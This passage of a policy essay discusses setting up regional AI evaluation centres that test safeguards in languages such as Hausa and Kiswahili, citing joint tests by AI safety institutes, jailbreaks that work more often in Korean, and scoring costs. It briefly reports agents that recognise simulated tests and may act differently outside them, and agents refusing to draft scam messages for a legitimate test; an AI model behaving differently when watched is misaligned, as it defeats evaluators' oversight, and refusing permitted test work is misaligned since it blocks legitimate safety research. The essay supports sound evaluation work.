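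One agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other 23 per cent. These low scores partly reflect failures on harmless tasks, which an agent could fail by refusing them or getting them wrong. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. They did slightly better in English overall, though Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages.

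Kenya's institute took only five months to move from scoring answers to writing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model in any of the tests. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and set the scoring. Of the four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the third test's design, only Kenya's didn't also run models.

Money does not fully explain why Kenya's institute didn't run any models, because Canada's didn't either. Both institutes may have chosen their roles. But only an institute that has run a test itself can be confident of repeating it next year without help. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, but public records don't show that it has its own computers.

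A regional centre in Nairobi could start by running Kenya's ten fraud tasks on five current open-weight models, with five attempts at each task. Those 250 runs would cost $5,000 at the $20 a run assumed earlier. That would be too few runs to rank the models reliably, but the staff would learn to do every step themselves.

### Are local languages a lasting speciality?

The best argument for specialising in local languages and uses is that the largest institutes do this work badly. In the third joint test, two AI models scored the agents' behaviour and people then checked the scores. The AI scorers disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India doesn't belong to the network, so no Indian institute was there to check the Telugu and Hindi results.

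The UN's scientific panel found weaker safeguards in languages with little training data. Leading AI developers acknowledge the problem in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from their association, the Frontier Model Forum. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Adan and colleagues cite 2025 research that found more harmful output in such languages, and a 2026 study that documents gaps in safety training data for African languages.

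A centre cannot assume that safeguards are weak in its own language, because the weakness varies between languages. In one part of the second joint test, the Korean reviewers found 127 cases where an attack worked in Korean or English but not both, and in 98 of them it worked in Korean. But results for French and English differed by only about one percentage point overall, and the models gave unacceptable answers about as often in Cantonese as in English.

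Developers could also close the gap between how models behave in Hausa and in English by hiring Hausa speakers, collecting more Hausa text and fixing most of the failures that a centre reports. If they do this well, a centre that tests only for that gap will slowly run out of work, though this would be a good result for its members.

Testing local uses should last longer as a speciality, because laws and criminals' methods keep changing. The Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese answers found that one prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. Even a perfect translation of that prompt would have been a useless test there. A fraud test depends even more on local knowledge, such as which documents a phone company in Kano asks for before it moves a number to a new SIM card.

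A centre known for its languages may never be asked to do anything else. Adan and colleagues use the researcher Marie-Therese Png's term "paradox of participation" to describe how people from poorer countries join a project but have little say over its money or priorities. For example, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona, but researchers elsewhere designed it and did the analysis. The analysis ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a lack of expensive computers does not explain why the hospitals were left out.

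Focusing on regional languages also raises a safety objection. A model that can break into a bank's network can do it whatever language its user speaks. If regional centres only ever study Kiswahili and Hausa, their governments will have to rely on other countries' assessments of the most dangerous abilities. I think this is a real drawback, but a new centre should accept it for its first few years, because the large institutes already study those abilities and nobody else is studying mobile-money fraud in Hausa. A centre could add cybersecurity later, once it had people who could run agents reliably.

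Whether the work becomes menial depends mostly on who controls it. Adan and colleagues recommend that each institute in a joint test lead the testing for at least one kind of harm, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models. They also want written terms that last several years and the right to keep using the tests afterwards.

The African projects suggest that a small amount of reliable computing is enough to make a difference. Adan and colleagues rated only two of the twelve projects as highly independent. One, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used about 20 hours of grant-funded chip time to study speech recognition. The other, by a South African team, studied sentiment in African languages on university hardware and some rented machines. A third project, IrokoBench, tested more models, but its team had to apply to five sources for temporary computing credits. A centre would do better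 to buy a small amount of computing than to accept a larger amount that a company can withdraw.

### How fast the methods age

The space centres were slow to add new subjects to their syllabuses of 1995 and 2001. GPS became fully operational in 1995, but the Nigerian centre didn't begin its satellite navigation course, which UNOOSA called "long-awaited", until 2014. At the directors' meeting that June, the centres were still asking UNOOSA for material on small satellites and disaster management.

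This did little harm, because the physics of radar did not change in the meantime. In 2002 the United Nations quoted the historian of science Lewis Pyenson, who thought that universities' slow, deliberate innovation was a burden and "also a great strength". Such slowness would be mainly a burden for a centre that tests AI.

A set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K shows how quickly a test can become outdated. When OpenAI published it in October 2021, the company's best system solved a little over half the problems. GPT-4 solved 92 per cent in March 2023. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used GSM8K in its first joint test in November 2024, members acknowledged that it was "likely saturated", meaning that strong models score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. They used it anyway to practise working together.

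A student who started a course like the space centres' the week GSM8K came out, and learned to use the test there, would have finished in July 2023, after nine months on the course and another year on the project at home. GPT-4 had made the test nearly useless four months earlier.

Tests of safeguards go out of date differently. If a chatbot refuses all 200 of a centre's requests in Hausa for help with fraud, its safeguards may have improved, or its developer may have trained it on those requests. The centre can check by writing 50 new ones. If the chatbot refuses those too, the improvement is probably real. A fraud test like this goes out of date mainly because criminals find new methods, so the centre needs a steady supply of recent cases from banks and the police.

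Simulated tools also become less convincing as models get better at detecting them. Seah and colleagues found at least seven English tasks in which an agent seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation. One agent created a fake identity, as asked, but advised its user to run such simulations responsibly. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, so evaluators will have to keep making their tools more realistic.

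Much of an evaluator's skill stays useful longer than any test. The network published its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, 20 months after its founding. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to decide exactly what they want to measure, check that a test measures it, keep questions private and compare automatic scores with human ones, all of which would have been good advice in 2021.

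The guidance would make a decent first month of a course, but the network excluded testing safeguards, testing agents, writing new tests and interpreting results. The Hausa fraud test needs all of these except testing agents. Members plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

An AI centre should therefore split its syllabus. The first part would teach statistics, test design, scoring and the interpretation of results, and a committee could revise it every three or four years. The second would cover whatever the centre was testing that term. Students would help run those tests, so their teachers would have to keep up with new models to do their jobs. A centre that only taught would lack this pressure and would soon be revising the second part as rarely as the first.

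### Would AI agents do the evaluators' work?

AI agents can program a test, draft variations of its questions and run it overnight. Scoring is harder to hand over to them, and it takes up most of the time spent on the Hausa test.

In the second joint test, Japanese reviewers read 400 answers from each of two models and judged 111 of the 800 unacceptable. The AI scorer had flagged 52 of those, slightly under half, and had flagged no acceptable ones. In the later test of agents, the two AI scorers' judgements differed from people's in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scorer and the language. Today's models are probably better at scoring, but a centre would have to check this in each of its languages.

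Even a poor scorer can save reviewers time if they also check a sample of the answers it doesn't flag. Suppose that 100 of the Hausa test's 2,500 answers are harmful and the scorer catches 50. The reviewers could read those 50 and a random fifth of the other 2,450 answers, 540 in all. At two minutes each, this would take 18 hours per reviewer instead of 83. They would expect to find about ten harmful answers in the sample, and could then estimate that the scorer had missed about 50 altogether. The likely range for the total number of harmful answers would be wide, roughly 75 to 140, but the reviewers could still tell a bank that the chatbot had a problem. If the developer wanted every failure, they would have to read the remaining answers too.

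The computing bill would probably rise, because an agent could turn 200 requests into 20,000 overnight and the centre would pay for each answer. The reviewers could still check a sample of about 500, so their hours need not grow. More frequent testing would also raise the bill. If the 15-person team tested its four models every quarter instead of twice a year, it would run 80 language tests instead of 40. Without AI scorers, the extra tests would need about four more full-time reviewers.

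I expect such a team to need fewer engineers within a few years, but about as many fraud and language specialists. The team should also avoid using one company's agent to judge the same company's model. Vij and colleagues chose a scorer unrelated to the two models they tested. Some agents will refuse to draft scam messages even for a legitimate test, so a centre may need an open-weight model to write them.

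### Who would have to act on a result?

No government or company would have to act on a regional centre's findings unless it had agreed to. The joint tests did not solve this problem, because the institutes ran them to improve their methods and kept the models' individual results anonymous. A Kenyan official can read that two models differed by 31 points in Kiswahili, but not which was safer.

There is some demand for results that officials could use. IDinsight, a research organisation, reports in *Governing AI takeaways from the 2026 AI for Good Global Summit* (2026) that officials at the UN's meetings in Geneva in July 2026 said repeatedly that they had no dependable way to evaluate the AI systems in front of them. IDinsight held a discussion of the problem there with the missions of Kenya and The Gambia.

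According to UK AISI's summary, France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with little money to establish first which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. They can then start with a quick test and go further only if it finds something. For the Hausa test, a central bank might decide in advance that it won't approve a chatbot that gives real help with more than 5 per cent of the fraud requests. The exact figure is debatable, but without one the bank could explain away almost any result.

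The centre's member states could also write a duty to respond into its founding agreement. If the centre reported a serious failure, the regulator that had asked for the test would have 60 days to publish what it intended to do, even if it planned no action. This would make a bad result harder to hide, and governments would accept it more easily than a duty to obey the centre because they would still make the decision.

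The easiest way to bind a developer is through a contract. A bank could require its supplier to fix any serious failure within 30 days and pay for a second test, and could end the contract if the system failed again. At first this would protect only that bank's customers, but a developer that had fixed its Hausa safeguards for one client would have little reason to withhold the fix from others.

Small countries would gain more if they accepted one another's results. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* summarises a discussion of AI testing in which participants wanted countries to have enough capacity that a test run in Nairobi would carry the same weight in New York. They thought this would require common definitions and measures, and reproducible tests. It would be more realistic to start with neighbouring countries. Uganda's central bank, for example, could agree to accept Kenyan results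 on mobile-money fraud, provided that its own staff could repeat part of each test.

The Paris Call may eventually help too. Its signatories committed to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. Courts are unlikely to enforce this political promise, and its drafters may have had richer countries' authorities in mind. But Sierra Leone signed the declaration, and its central bank could adopt a regional centre's fraud test in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language, as a national standard and then ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral to meet it.
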